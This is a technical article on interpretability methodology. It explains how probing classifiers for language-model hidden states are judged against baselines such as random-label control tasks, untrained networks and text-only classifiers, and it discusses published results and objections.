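# Baselines for probing experiments: separating what a language model encodes from what the probe learns

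## What a probe measures and what its accuracy leaves open

A probe, or probing classifier, is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen property from a neural network's internal activations. For a language model, the property might be a word's part of speech, a review's sentiment, or the state of a program partway through its run. The activations are long lists of unlabelled numbers, and a classifier that recovers a property from them looks like evidence that the model represents that property. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method back to studies of word vectors from 2015 and reviews the doubts raised as it spread. One of those doubts is the main reason probing experiments need baselines. The probe itself learns from labelled examples, so its accuracy reflects both what the model encodes and what the probe learned from the labels.

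### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models use an architecture called the transformer. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) explains that the most common variant learns by next-word prediction, which means estimating the next token from the tokens so far. The model has a stack of layers, and at every token position each layer takes in a vector and outputs a new one, drawing on the vectors at earlier positions. The vector at a given token and layer is called a hidden state. Information in these models flows only from left to right, so the hidden state at the third token depends only on the first three tokens.

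Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a model of 350 million parameters on programs for a robot on a grid. In a simplified version of their experiment, the text first places the robot facing north and then reads "turn right, move, turn left", with each command as one token. The robot's heading becomes east, stays east, and goes back to north, but the text states only the starting heading. The experimenter tries to read the current heading from the model's hidden state at each command, which in Jin and Rinard's experiment was a vector of 1,024 numbers, averaged over the layers.

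### How a probe learns and how researchers score it

The experimenter runs the model over many programs with its weights frozen. At each command, she records the hidden state and the true heading, which an interpreter computes by executing the commands. She trains the probe on one part of the resulting pairs, adjusting only the probe's parameters to reduce its errors, and scores it on the held-out part. Accuracy is the share of held-out headings that the probe gets right. With four equally common headings, blind guessing gets 25%.

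Probes differ in how much they can compute. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) compared three kinds for part-of-speech tagging. A linear probe, softmax(A*h* + *b*), scores each label with a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state *h*, plus a constant, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe adds hidden layers between *h* and the scores. MLP-1 has one hidden layer and computes softmax(W₂ *g*(W₁*h*)), where *g* replaces negative numbers with zero. MLP-2 has two.

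Suppose a hidden state held only a list of the robot's commands, with one slot for each position. Two right turns reverse the robot, and so do two left turns, while a right and a left cancel out in either order. A linear probe adds up a separate score for each command in each slot. The scores for the two reversing programs have the same total as the scores for the two cancelling programs, so no choice of weights gets all four programs right. A probe with one hidden layer can get them all right. This extra power is useful if the model stores the heading in a form that a linear probe can't read, but if the model doesn't store the heading at all, the probe may compute it from the commands and make it look as if the model does.

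Reading a heading is semantic probing, or probing for what a text describes or does, whereas part-of-speech tagging concerns the text's form. The distinction matters for the choice of baseline because a hidden state can fully encode a program's form without encoding anything about what the program does.

### What else could produce a high score

Belinkov imagines an experiment with a result of 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The answer depends on what the result is compared with. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports a probe that identifies which of ten emotions a text describes with 63.6% accuracy at its best layer, against 10.0% for chance. But a classifier that sees only weighted word counts reaches 54.6%, and a probe on the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before any layer has processed them, reaches 54.5%. The probe's advantage is therefore about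 54 points over chance but only about nine over either of these baselines. In the same experiment, a probe trained on randomly permuted labels scored 10.6%. That result rules out less than it might seem to, because fully shuffled labels leave nothing consistent to learn, and almost any probe trained on them would score near chance.

If the heading probe scores 90%, the model may be keeping track of which way the robot faces, as a researcher would like to conclude, but several other explanations are possible.

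The probe may have memorized which label goes with which word. Testing on held-out data does not rule this out, because the same words appear in the training and test data. If a probe can identify a word from its hidden state, it can look up the label that word had in training. Hewitt and Liang tested how far such lookup goes by giving every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label (a control task), and their MLP-1 probe still got 92.8% of the labels right. In the robot's language, the lookup could cover whole programs. About a fifth of the way through training, Jin and Rinard's model produced the same program for every prompt, nine "pick marker" commands in a row. Their probes could score well in this early phase because there was so little to fit.

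The heading probe may also succeed only because the architecture passes the input through. Even a transformer with random weights, which has learned nothing, has different hidden states after "turn right" and "turn left" because the input vectors differ. Belinkov cites several studies in which probes recovered a significant amount of information from randomized networks. If the heading probe does nearly as well on such a network, its accuracy is little evidence of what training put into the model.

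Surface features of the text can also reveal the label. If nearly every program in the dataset starts with the robot facing north and contains a single turn, the word "left" or "right" is usually enough to predict the robot's final heading without a language model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) describes probes for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. For one of its two models, Gemma, a word-count classifier on the responses came within 0.01 to 0.03 of the probe's AUC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). For the other model, Llama, the gap was 0.03 to 0.08. The larger gap is some evidence that the activations added something, though a better text classifier might close part of it. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares its probes for authorship with four baselines: character sequences, word sequences, 14 surface statistics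 such as text length, and the average input embedding.

It is harder to rule out that the model kept only the text and the probe computed the meaning. The model's hidden state might hold a transcript of the starting position and the commands so far, and the probe might have learned from its labels to execute them. Jin and Rinard call this the syntactic record hypothesis. It differs from memorization because the probe has learned a general rule and will get new programs right. It also differs from the model simply passing its input through, since training may well have led the model to keep a cleaner transcript than a random network would. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction between a property that is encoded in a representation and one that is only computable from it. A word-count baseline does not separate the two. *Geometry of Confabulation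 and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) accepts a probe as evidence of model-internal information only if it beats both the most common label and a classifier on the prompt text. This is a sensible minimum, but a probe that executes a transcript would easily pass it, because a word-count classifier cannot execute commands in order.

Finally, the model may encode the heading but never use it. Barez and colleagues note that a hidden state can contain information from earlier processing that no later layer uses. In that case, the model still encodes the heading, but the heading doesn't help produce the model's output. Researchers rather easily go from claiming that a model encodes a property to claiming that it uses the property. Belinkov describes experiments in which every training example had the same value for some property, so the property could not help the model with its task, but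 probes could still learn to predict it.

Some of the 90% may come from lookup, some from a transcript and some from a heading that the model does track. A low score is no easier to interpret. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes in its summary of the literature that a failed linear probe shows only that the property is not linearly readable at that point in the network.

### Why a lossless encoding makes accuracy ambiguous

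Several of these explanations depend on Hewitt and Liang's point, made in their introduction, that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from a lossless encoding of the input.

Let *x* be the text and *h* = *f*(*x*) the hidden state. Lossless means that different texts always give different hidden states, so one can in principle recover *x* from *h*. Let *T* be any rule that assigns labels to texts. Then *T*(*f*⁻¹(*h*)), which recovers the text and applies the rule, is a function of the hidden state alone and makes no mistakes. For the robot, number the headings clockwise from north as 0 to 3. *T* then gives the current heading as the starting heading, plus the number of right turns, minus the number of left turns, modulo 4. An expressive probe can learn this sum from examples.

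But the argument holds for any rule *T*, not just the true one. An equally perfect function exists for a robot that turns left when the text reads "turn right", and for labels assigned at random. A powerful enough probe can therefore reach perfect accuracy whenever the encoding is lossless, even if the model has learned nothing about turning.

Real models seem to be lossless very nearly always. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a standard decoder-only transformer with random starting weights, two different prompts share a last-token hidden state with probability zero, and that ordinary gradient training preserves this. The proof needs smooth components, and deliberate choices such as rounding the numbers coarsely can break it. The paper also reports no collisions in billions of comparisons on six trained models.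 In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) reconstructed prompts from the last layer's hidden states in GPT-2, a small model. Their widest search recovered 97.5% of 200 ten-token prompts exactly.

Still, not every probe can learn everything. Słowikowski and Majewski had the model's own weights and a hidden state for every position, whereas a probe typically gets one vector and a finite set of labelled examples. Arbitrary labels also take much more data to learn than a rule, because each one has to appear in the training set. Actual probes meet the conditions of being "sufficiently expressive" and having "enough data" to some unknown degree. Raw accuracy is therefore hard to interpret, because it rises both when the model encodes more of the answer and when the probe learns to compute more of it.

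### Where an experimenter can intervene

A second paper by Jin and Rinard, *Latent Causal Probing* (2024), traces how the probed property affects the probe's accuracy. The robot's movement rules shape the text the model learned from, and they also generate the labels used to train and score the probe. Only the influence through the model's training is relevant to what the model learned, but raw accuracy combines all three.

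An experimenter can separate these influences by changing one thing and holding the rest fixed. She can change the labels by replacing each heading with a random one, or change the weights by running the same programs through an untrained copy of the network. She can also change the meaning that generates the labels by swapping what "turn right" and "turn left" do in the interpreter. The text stays the same, but a robot that starts out facing north now faces west after "turn right" instead of east. After "turn right, move, turn left", the robot faces north under both meanings, so comparing labels only at that point would not reveal the change. Finally, she can change the hidden states by overwriting whatever seems to represent "east" and letting the model continue from there.

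Researchers use the word "interventional" for both of the last two experiments, which are very different. Jin and Rinard's interventional baseline changes the meaning assigned to the model's text. The text, hidden states and output stay the same, and researchers train a new probe on the new labels. Comparing the two probes' accuracies bears on whether the model or the probe supplied the meaning. Belinkov uses "intervention" for edits to the representations, which change the model's computation. Researchers then check whether its output changes, which bears on whether the model uses the property. The names "semantic intervention" and "hidden-state intervention" distinguish the two.

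The text-only baseline fits none of these four places, since it leaves the hidden states out altogether.

| Rival explanation of high accuracy | Control | What the experimenter changes |
|---|---|---|
| The probe memorized word-to-label pairs | Control task | The labels, which become random |
| The architecture passed the input through | Untrained-network baseline | The model's weights |
| Surface features of the text gave the label away | Text-only baseline | The classifier's input, which is text in place of hidden states |
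| The model kept the text and the probe computed the meaning | Semantic intervention baseline | The meaning that generates the labels |
| The model encodes the property but does not use it | Hidden-state intervention | The hidden states |

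## Random-label control tasks

Hewitt and Liang designed a control task to measure how well a probe can do by memorizing the label each word had in training. The task keeps the sentences, the hidden states and the set of possible labels, but replaces the real labels with random ones that are fixed for each word. The language model can't have learned these labels during its own training, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorized them.

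### Building a control task

For part-of-speech tagging, the construction has four steps:

1. List every distinct word in the dataset.
2. For each word, draw one tag at random from the 45 in the tagset and keep it fixed. Draw each tag about as often as it occurs in the real data, so that common tags stay common.
3. Relabel the dataset by giving every occurrence of a word that word's random tag, whatever the sentence.
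4. Train a new probe of the same design on the same hidden states with the new tags, and score it on held-out sentences.

Suppose the draw makes "run" a preposition. It then has that tag in both "they run" and "a long run", although it is really a verb in the first and a noun in the second. The label depends only on the word, a property Hewitt and Liang call structure, so a probe can apply the tags it memorized to new sentences. The second property, which they call randomness, is that each word's tag is drawn independently of the others. Real tags follow patterns, such as most words ending in "-ly" being adverbs, but knowing the random tag of "dog" doesn't help predict the tag of "cat". The probe therefore has to identify the word from its hidden state and memorize each word's tag separately.

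Dependency parsing needs a different kind of random label. Each word attaches to the word it depends on, called its head. In "the dog barked", "the" attaches to "dog" and "dog" attaches to "barked". The probe has to pick out the position of each word's head. A fixed random position can't serve as the control label, because a word labelled "position 17" would have no valid answer in a ten-word sentence. So Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word one of three behaviours, with equal probability: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last word. If "dog" is assigned to attach to the last word, its correct answer is position 3 in a three-word sentence and position 10 in a ten-word one. The resulting edges don't form a proper tree, but this doesn't affect the comparison, because the real task is also scored one edge at a time.

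### Selectivity and its ceiling

Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A selective probe does well on the real task but is poor at memorizing each word's label, so memorization is a less likely explanation of its score.

The reverse inference, from low selectivity to memorization, is weaker. If a probe gets 97% on the real task and 93% on the control task, its selectivity is only 4 points. The control score measures how well the probe can do by lookup, but on the real task the same probe may have found a direction in the hidden states that separates nouns from verbs, without memorizing anything. The experimenter therefore can't tell from low selectivity whether the probe memorized the real task, and can't attribute 4 points to the model and 93 to the probe's memory.

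Control accuracy also has a ceiling below 100%, because a probe can't memorize the tag of a word it never saw in training. The ceiling is the share of held-out occurrences whose word appeared in the training part, plus the share from correct guesses on the rest. If 97% of held-out occurrences are of words seen in training and the probe guesses 10% of the rest correctly, the ceiling is 97.3%. A control accuracy of 93% would then mean that the probe had memorized nearly all the tags it could. The ceiling varies with the dataset and the split, so an experimenter should calculate it before interpreting a selectivity score.

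### The 2019 experiments on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a bidirectional language model from 2018 with two recurrent layers. Most of their experiments used the first layer. The sentences came from the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated corpus with 39,832 training sentences in the standard split. ELMo is far smaller and simpler than current models, so the numbers below are useful mainly for comparison with one another.

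On part-of-speech tagging, the linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. MLP-1, the more powerful probe, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. It gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the control task, so there is much less reason to credit its slightly higher tagging accuracy to ELMo. Even the linear probe was quite good at memorizing, which was perhaps less expected, since researchers had often chosen linear probes on the assumption that they were too simple to learn much on their own.

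The table gives real-task accuracy, control accuracy and selectivity, in that order, for three versions of each probe. The default probes had full-rank weight matrices or 1,000-unit hidden layers, and no regularization. The last column gives results for the settings that Hewitt and Liang picked by hand after seeing the control results. Some selectivity values are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

| Task and probe | Default | With dropout of 0.4 | Chosen with control tasks |
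|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, linear | 97.2 / 71.2 / 26.0 | 97.1 / 67.3 / 29.8 | 97.0 / 64.0 / 33.0 |
| Tagging, MLP-1 | 97.3 / 92.8 / 4.5 | 97.5 / 93.4 / 4.1 | 97.2 / 80.6 / 16.6 |
| Tagging, MLP-2 | 97.3 / 93.2 / 4.2 | 97.4 / 94.1 / 3.4 | 97.2 / 81.7 / 15.4 |
| Dependency edges, bilinear | 89.0 / 82.4 / 6.6 | 90.4 / 73.7 / 16.7 | 91.0 / 83.1 / 7.9 |
| Dependency edges, MLP-1 | 92.3 / 93.0 / −0.7 | 93.8 / 93.1 / 0.7 | 90.5 / 84.3 / 6.2 |
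| Dependency edges, MLP-2 | 93.9 / 92.0 / 1.9 | 94.7 / 93.5 / 1.3 | 92.8 / 89.8 / 3.0 |

The bilinear probe is the equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words. It scores each candidate head by multiplying the two words' hidden states through a single weight matrix. With default settings, its selectivity is 6.6. The paper's text gives 16.7 for the default, but its table lists that figure for the version with dropout.

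The choice of probe is harder for dependency edges. MLP-1 beat the bilinear probe by 3.3 points on the real task, but its selectivity was negative because it learned the random attachments slightly better than the real ones. Among the versions chosen with control tasks, MLP-1 was slightly less accurate than the bilinear probe on the real task, but MLP-2 was still 1.8 points more accurate. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a bilinear function can't extract everything ELMo encodes about sentence structure, and that an experimenter may reasonably prefer an MLP here and tune it for selectivity.

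### Which limits on the probe worked

Researchers had long agreed that probes should not be too complex, but they mostly chose how to limit complexity out of habit. Hewitt and Liang tested the common methods one at a time, checking whether each lowered accuracy on the control task without lowering accuracy on the real task much.

Making the probe narrower was the best way to lower control accuracy while preserving real accuracy. Cutting the hidden layer of MLP-1 from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its control accuracy on tagging from 92.8% to 80.6% and its real accuracy by only 0.1 points. With 10 units, the probe has to compress each hidden state into ten numbers, which is enough to separate nouns from verbs but leaves little room for thousands of unrelated word-to-tag pairs. Limiting the linear probe's weight matrix to rank 10 had a similar effect. For dependency edges, a hidden layer of about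 50 units was a better compromise.

Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, also helped, especially on dependency edges, but only at some strengths. The experimenter can't identify those strengths from real-task accuracy, so she has to run the control task.

Training on fewer sentences raised selectivity on tagging. The usual explanation is that a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a long list of arbitrary pairs. But cutting the training set from 39,832 sentences to 400 also lowers the highest possible accuracy on the control task, because many held-out words never appear in training and no probe could learn their random tags. Part of the gain therefore comes from a harder control task, not a weaker probe. The method failed on dependency edges because accuracy on the real task fell too far.

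Dropout was the most popular method at the time, but it did little to make the MLPs more selective. It switches off a random part of the probe's inputs and hidden units at each training step, so that the probe can't rely too heavily on any one of them. On tagging, dropout of 0.4 slightly lowered the selectivity of both MLPs. One likely reason is that dropout is meant to close the gap between training and test accuracy, and memorized words cause little gap here because most of them reappear in the test sentences. Dropout did help the bilinear probe, raising its selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7 and its real accuracy by 1.4 points, which made it more selective than the hand-picked version. Stopping training early made little difference on tagging, though it helped the MLPs on dependency edges.

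### Comparing two layers

Hewitt and Liang's probes tagged parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, but were more selective on the second. Earlier studies had found the same accuracy difference, and the natural reading was that the first layer represents parts of speech better. The linear probe's accuracy fell only from 97.2% on the first layer to 96.6% on the second, while its control accuracy fell from 71.2% to 65.2%, so its selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4. MLP-1 followed the same pattern, with selectivity rising from 4.5 to 8.8.

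This suggests that the probe may have used word identity more on the first layer than on the second. The first layer is closer to the input, so its hidden states make it easier to tell which word is at a given position, and word identity is a strong clue to part of speech. The second layer could therefore represent grammatical category just as well, with its slightly lower accuracy reflecting less help from word identity. The experiment doesn't settle whether this explanation is right, but it does show that a 0.6-point difference in accuracy is too small to rank the layers.

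The results for dependency edges are mixed, although Hewitt and Liang describe the second layer as more selective for every probe. Only MLP-1 was more selective on the second layer, at 1.4 compared with −1.0 on the first. The bilinear probe's selectivity fell from 6.7 on the first layer to 6.2 on the second, and its accuracy on the real task dropped by more than five points.

### Choosing what to randomize over

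Much of a control task's value depends on which occurrences share a random label, a choice that is easy to overlook. In the tagging control, all occurrences of a word share one label. Many experimenters instead draw a new label for every occurrence, or equivalently shuffle the labels across the whole dataset, because it takes one line of code.

Giving every occurrence of a word its own random label tests something different from giving each word one fixed random label. If every "dog" has its own random tag, remembering the tags from training doesn't help the probe label the next "dog". A powerful probe may fit the training labels perfectly and a weak one may not, yet both will score near chance on held-out data. Selectivity is then real accuracy minus chance for any probe, and it doesn't measure memorization. *From Encoding to Generation* used permuted labels as a control of this kind. Hewitt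 and Liang contrast their method with a well-known 2017 experiment that gave every training example its own random label. That experiment was informative because it measured accuracy on the training data, and fitting noise takes capacity. Selectivity uses held-out accuracy, which doesn't depend on how much noise the probe has fitted. Shuffling every label is still a reasonable check for bugs in the scoring code or a wrong estimate of chance.

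The experimenter should attach the random labels to whatever the probe could recognize again in the test data and use as a shortcut. In tagging, this is the word. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict from the last word before a verb whether the verb would be singular or plural. They tied the control labels to that last word because the training and test data shared last words but no sentence openings.

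#### When nothing carries over

In one case from the same study, control labels fixed per type behave like labels drawn per item. Wang and colleagues probed two small models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, at 19 points during their training. In five of the twelve tasks, a linear probe was trained to predict a statistic of a word or a short word sequence, such as how probable a word is given the word before it. For the control, each distinct word, pair or triple got a random value. But no word, pair or triple appeared in both the training and test data for its task. A control probe could learn the random values in the training data, but the test data contained only new words, pairs or triples.

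Wang and colleagues scored these tasks with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a probe that always predicts the average, and negative for a probe that does worse than that. The control probes' R² was negative throughout, because they had fitted random values and were then tested on pairs with unrelated values. Selectivity is the real R² minus the control R², so a negative control score raises it. With a real R² of 0.60 and a control R² of −0.10, selectivity would be 0.70. As they point out, selectivity was higher than the real probe's own score on all five tasks. The excess is a by-product of the split and is not evidence about what the model encodes.

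Because of the split, the real probe can't have memorized the test pairs, which it never saw in training. But for the pair and triple tasks, the researchers kept only test sequences whose parts had appeared in training, so a probe could still have learned something about each single word and combined the results. Control labels would have tested for this if they had been attached to single words instead of pairs.

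#### When selectivity is negative

By contrast, selectivity was negative on two other tasks in the study, in both models and at all 19 points in training. One task was to predict the distance and direction from a word to its head, grouped into nine bins. The other was to predict the number of steps from a word to the root of the parse, grouped into twelve bins. In these tasks, the control labels belonged to words that did recur in the test data.

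Wang and colleagues explain that a linear probe can easily read a word's identity from the hidden state, whereas the distance to its head depends mostly on the rest of the sentence. The random labels were so much easier to learn than the real ones that selectivity was negative. Selectivity on both tasks still rose steadily during training while control scores barely changed, so most of the rise must have come from better real scores. A model can therefore be learning a property even when its selectivity is negative. Experimenters also shouldn't use selectivity to compare one property with another, because part of the difference will come from how much each property depends on context.

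#### Positions in a chain of thought

The recognizable unit doesn't have to be a word. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) took the hidden states that a model produces while writing out its reasoning and copied each one into a second run, where the model had to answer the same question directly. They labelled a state "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. A linear probe predicted this label from the state alone with an AUC, averaged over 25 reasoning tasks, of 0.836 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.796 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

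Earlier positions in the chain recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe that could tell only whether a state came from the 10th or the 200th token would do better than chance. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore built two controls based on position.

In the first control, all states at a given position get the same random label, with the overall success rate preserved. This is the tagging control applied to positions instead of words. Since every chain has a 10th token, the labels carry over to new questions, and a probe can succeed only by identifying a state's position in the chain. The second control keeps the real labels at their positions but shuffles them among the questions. If 30 of 200 questions had a state labeled as recovering at position 40, 30 still do after the shuffle, but not the same 30. A probe can learn at most how often each position succeeds.

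For LLaMA, control probes reached an average AUC of 0.615 on the first control and 0.552 on the second, which gives selectivities of 0.221 and 0.284. Chance is 0.5, so position helped somewhat. The second control tests the worry about position more directly, because it preserves the regularity that the real probe might have exploited. Selectivity against the second control was positive for all 50 combinations of model and task. Against the first control, it was slightly negative for one combination, Qwen on a causal judgement task, where the real probe scored only 0.524.

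The second control also shows that drawing labels item by item isn't always a mistake. Its shuffle leaves one pattern intact, so the control score measures how well a probe can do with that pattern alone. Shuffling across the whole dataset would have destroyed the pattern. But neither control accounts for the text at each position. A probe that recognized certain tokens, such as a number that is the answer, would count as selective under both.

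#### A study that left the control out

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, tested whether language models encode how many times a letter occurs in a word. They trained linear probes on words grouped by count and put each word in only one of the training, development and test sets. They used no control task, arguing that this split already prevents memorization.

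They are right about whole words. If the training and test sets shared no words, control labels fixed per word would never carry over to the test set. The control probe would then score near chance, and selectivity would look high for any probe, much as in the word-pair tasks above. Such a split is also the more direct remedy, because it removes the opportunity to memorize, while a control task only measures the probe's capacity to do so.

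Still, the argument holds only for the unit that Datta and colleagues kept separate between training and test data. In one setting, their probe predicts the letter count of a whole word from the hidden state of its last token. Different words can end in the same token. Depending on how the model splits them, "distribution" and "contribution" might share one, and a probe could learn which count usually goes with it. A control with labels fixed per final token would still have been informative there. In another setting, they probed single tokens and kept the tokens themselves separate, which avoids this problem.

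### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probing needs baselines but reject control tasks. They argue that combining structure and randomness produces a trivial task that doesn't resemble language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, so a tagger has to use the sentence to decide, but in the control task "love" always has the same tag. The best possible solution needs no learned parameters. It looks up the word's tag in the training data and, if the word is new, guesses the most common tag.

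This criticism describes the control task correctly but is less damaging than it sounds. The task is meant to reward only lookup, because lookup is the rival explanation being tested. It is also trivial only if the words are given. The probe gets hidden states and has to recover the words from them, which is why control accuracy on the same layer of ELMo ranged from 64.0% to 94.1% across probes. The point about ambiguity has some merit, because a control without ambiguous words can't test whether the probe learned from its labels how to use context. High selectivity therefore leaves that possibility open.

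Pimentel and colleagues also question penalizing probes for memorization. Knowing a language involves a great deal of memorization, such as learning words, so choosing probes by selectivity favours those that are bad at something speakers do all the time. More broadly, they treat probing as measuring how much information the hidden states carry about a property, and on that view the most accurate probe is always the best one.

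Whether this objection succeeds depends on whether the model or the probe did the memorizing. If ELMo learned during its training that "dog" is a noun, an experimenter will want the probe to find that. If the probe learned it from the labels, crediting ELMo would be a mistake. The control task concerns only the second case. But selectivity can't separate the two on the real task, because a probe that reads word identities well has a high control accuracy whether or not it needed them for the real task. An experimenter who always picks the most selective probe may therefore discard one that was reading information the model encodes. This is a good reason to report selectivity next to accuracy rather than maximize it.

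Hewitt and Liang noticed that their MLP-1 probe often mislabeled singular proper nouns ending in "-s", such as "Systems" in a company name, as plural. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. They suspect that the MLP combined signs of plurality and of being a name into a category that ELMo itself may not represent. Pimentel and colleagues see the same errors as a reason to use a better probe rather than a more selective one, because MLP-1 makes fewer mistakes overall. But overall accuracy doesn't really answer the suspicion, since a probe can get more tags right precisely because it combines features on its own. Neither group checked how ELMo represents such names, so the suspicion is untested.

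#### Does control accuracy belong to the probe alone?

Hewitt and Liang write that control tasks "can only be learned by the probe itself". Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this claim in *Probing via Prompting*. They read parts of speech from GPT-2 using a linear probe, an MLP probe, and a method with no added classifier, which trained a prefix of 200 artificial tokens to make GPT-2 itself output the tag. They ran all three methods on the real tags and on a control task with each word given one fixed tag at random, using both the trained GPT-2 and a copy with randomly reset weights.

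| Method | Trained GPT-2: real / control / selectivity | Random GPT-2: real / control / selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 / 74.48 / 19.80 | 13.14 / 7.66 / 5.48 |
| MLP probe | 94.01 / 69.58 / 24.43 | 47.89 / 45.71 / 2.18 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 / 48.75 / 40.81 | 38.84 / 35.76 / 3.08 |

Li and colleagues conclude that control accuracy depends essentially on the representations as well as the probe. If it depended on the probe alone, changing the model's weights shouldn't affect it, yet it was lower on the random model than on the trained one for all three methods. Prompting looks like the method most prone to memorize when judged by selectivity on the trained model, but it learned almost nothing on the random model, where its control accuracy fell from 74.48% to 7.66%.

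They are right that the sentence is too strong. To memorize a word's label, a probe first has to recognize the word, and some hidden states make this easier than others. Hewitt and Liang relied on this when they compared ELMo's two layers, so the finding corrects their description of the method more than their use of it. The direction of the effect also varies. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe had a control accuracy of 75.7% on an untrained network that took in ELMo's trained word vectors, compared with 71.2% on ELMo's first layer.

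Selectivity should be interpreted cautiously as a measure of the probe, because a difference in selectivity between two models or two layers may come entirely from how easily a probe can tell words apart. The prompting result is harder to interpret because the prefix works through all of GPT-2's layers, so its ability to memorize may come largely from the trained model. Wherever that ability comes from, the 74.48% accuracy on random tags is a reason for caution about ruling out word lookup as an explanation for the 94.28% accuracy.

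These results also show why the random tags should have realistic frequencies. A probe that always guesses the most common tag has learned nothing about any word, but it would get 12.58% on the real task and 6.58% on the control, for a selectivity of 6.0. This is slightly more than prompting got on the random model.

### Why random labels can't test the syntactic record hypothesis

Under the syntactic record hypothesis, the model encodes only a transcript of the commands, and the probe executes them. A control task would have to show that the meaning comes from such a probe rather than the model.

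The first difficulty is choosing what to randomize over. If each command gets a random heading, so that "move" is always labelled south and "turn left" always east, the probe has only a few labels to memorize, and almost any probe that can recognize the latest command will score close to 100% on the control task. The real heading depends on the whole sequence, so selectivity will be near zero or negative, as it was for the distance between a word and its head, even if the model tracks the robot perfectly. If instead each distinct program gets a random heading, most programs in the test set will be new, and the control probe will score near chance. Selectivity will then be high even if the model encodes only the list of commands.

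Choosing a better unit wouldn't help, because the suspect probe has learned a general rule for the heading rather than memorized labels. Random labels follow no such rule, so a probe that is excellent at learning rules but poor at memorizing will get high accuracy on the real task and low accuracy on the control task, which gives it high selectivity. A probe that only reads off a heading computed by the model will get the same results.

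The control labels can distinguish these two probes only if their rule is about as easy for a probe to learn from a transcript as the real one, but would not have helped the model during training.

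## How powerful the probe should be

A probe too weak to do the arithmetic can't work out the robot's heading from a transcript of its commands, so if a linear probe reads headings correctly, the model has probably done some of the computation. But a weak probe may fail to detect something the model encodes, and a strong one may do computation that the experimenter then credits to the model.

### What each side can claim

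The best argument for weak probes is that a hidden state helps the model only if later layers can use it, and each layer does a limited amount of computation. If extracting the heading takes a large network and a million examples, the later layers may not be able to extract it either. Pimentel and colleagues, who favour strong probes, grant that simple ones may reveal whether information has a structure that later users can easily exploit. A weak probe also has less capacity to learn the task from its labels, although Hewitt and Liang's linear probe still memorized most of the random tags.

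A stronger probe is useful when a linear probe fails, because the model may still encode the property nonlinearly. Next-word prediction doesn't force a model to store each property along a direction that a linear probe can find. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) used a stronger probe to test this possibility after linear probes had found little about spatial relations in the last layer of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. An MLP with two hidden layers raised the score only from 0.066 to 0.086, while a linear probe on simple word counts reached 0.359. The relation was therefore probably missing from that layer rather than encoded nonlinearly.

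### What an unlimited probe would measure

Pimentel and colleagues give the strong probe a mathematical defence. The quantity they want to estimate is mutual information, the number of bits that the hidden state *R* provides about the label *T*:

I(*T*; *R*) = H(*T*) − H(*T* | *R*)

H(*T*), the entropy, is the uncertainty about the label before seeing anything, which is 2 bits for four equally common headings. H(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the hidden state. The argument then has four steps:

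1. Nobody knows H(*T* | *R*), but the probe's cross-entropy gives an upper bound on it. Cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ *q*, where *q* is the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. On average, no probe can do better than one that assigns the true probabilities.
2. H(*T*) minus the cross-entropy is therefore a lower bound on the mutual information. The better the probe, the tighter the bound, so the experimenter should use the best-scoring probe she can train, however large it is.
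3. The model computes *R* from the text *S*, and processing can only lose information. This is the data-processing inequality, and it gives I(*T*; *R*) ≤ I(*T*; *S*).
4. If the encoding is lossless, one can also compute *S* from *R*, so the same inequality holds in the other direction. The two quantities are equal.

The text fully determines the robot's heading, so the text and a lossless hidden state both carry the full 2 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues' proof implies that an untrained transformer's hidden state almost certainly carries them too, so a perfect probe would find no difference between an untrained transformer and a trained one.

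Pimentel and colleagues accept this consequence and doubt that it makes sense to probe for the amount of information. They recommend studying ease of extraction instead, but they don't define it. Their argument for using the strongest probe is valid if mutual information is the target, but it also shows that mutual information is a poor target for anyone who wants to know what a model learned.

One way to define ease of extraction is to fix a family of probes, such as all linear ones, and count only the information that this family can use. Researchers call this predictive V-information, where V is the family. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that computation can increase this quantity even when it adds no mutual information. A model that works out the heading and stores it as a direction adds nothing to the 2 bits already in the text, but it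 makes those bits available to a linear probe. Under this definition, an experimenter must specify the family of probes before she can say how much information the hidden state contains.

### Control functions and the gain

Pimentel and colleagues also propose a baseline of their own, the control function. Unlike a control task, it keeps the real labels and replaces the hidden states with something poorer. Their version swaps each hidden state for a fixed vector that depends only on the word, which removes the influence of the sentence. The gain is the information lost in the swap:

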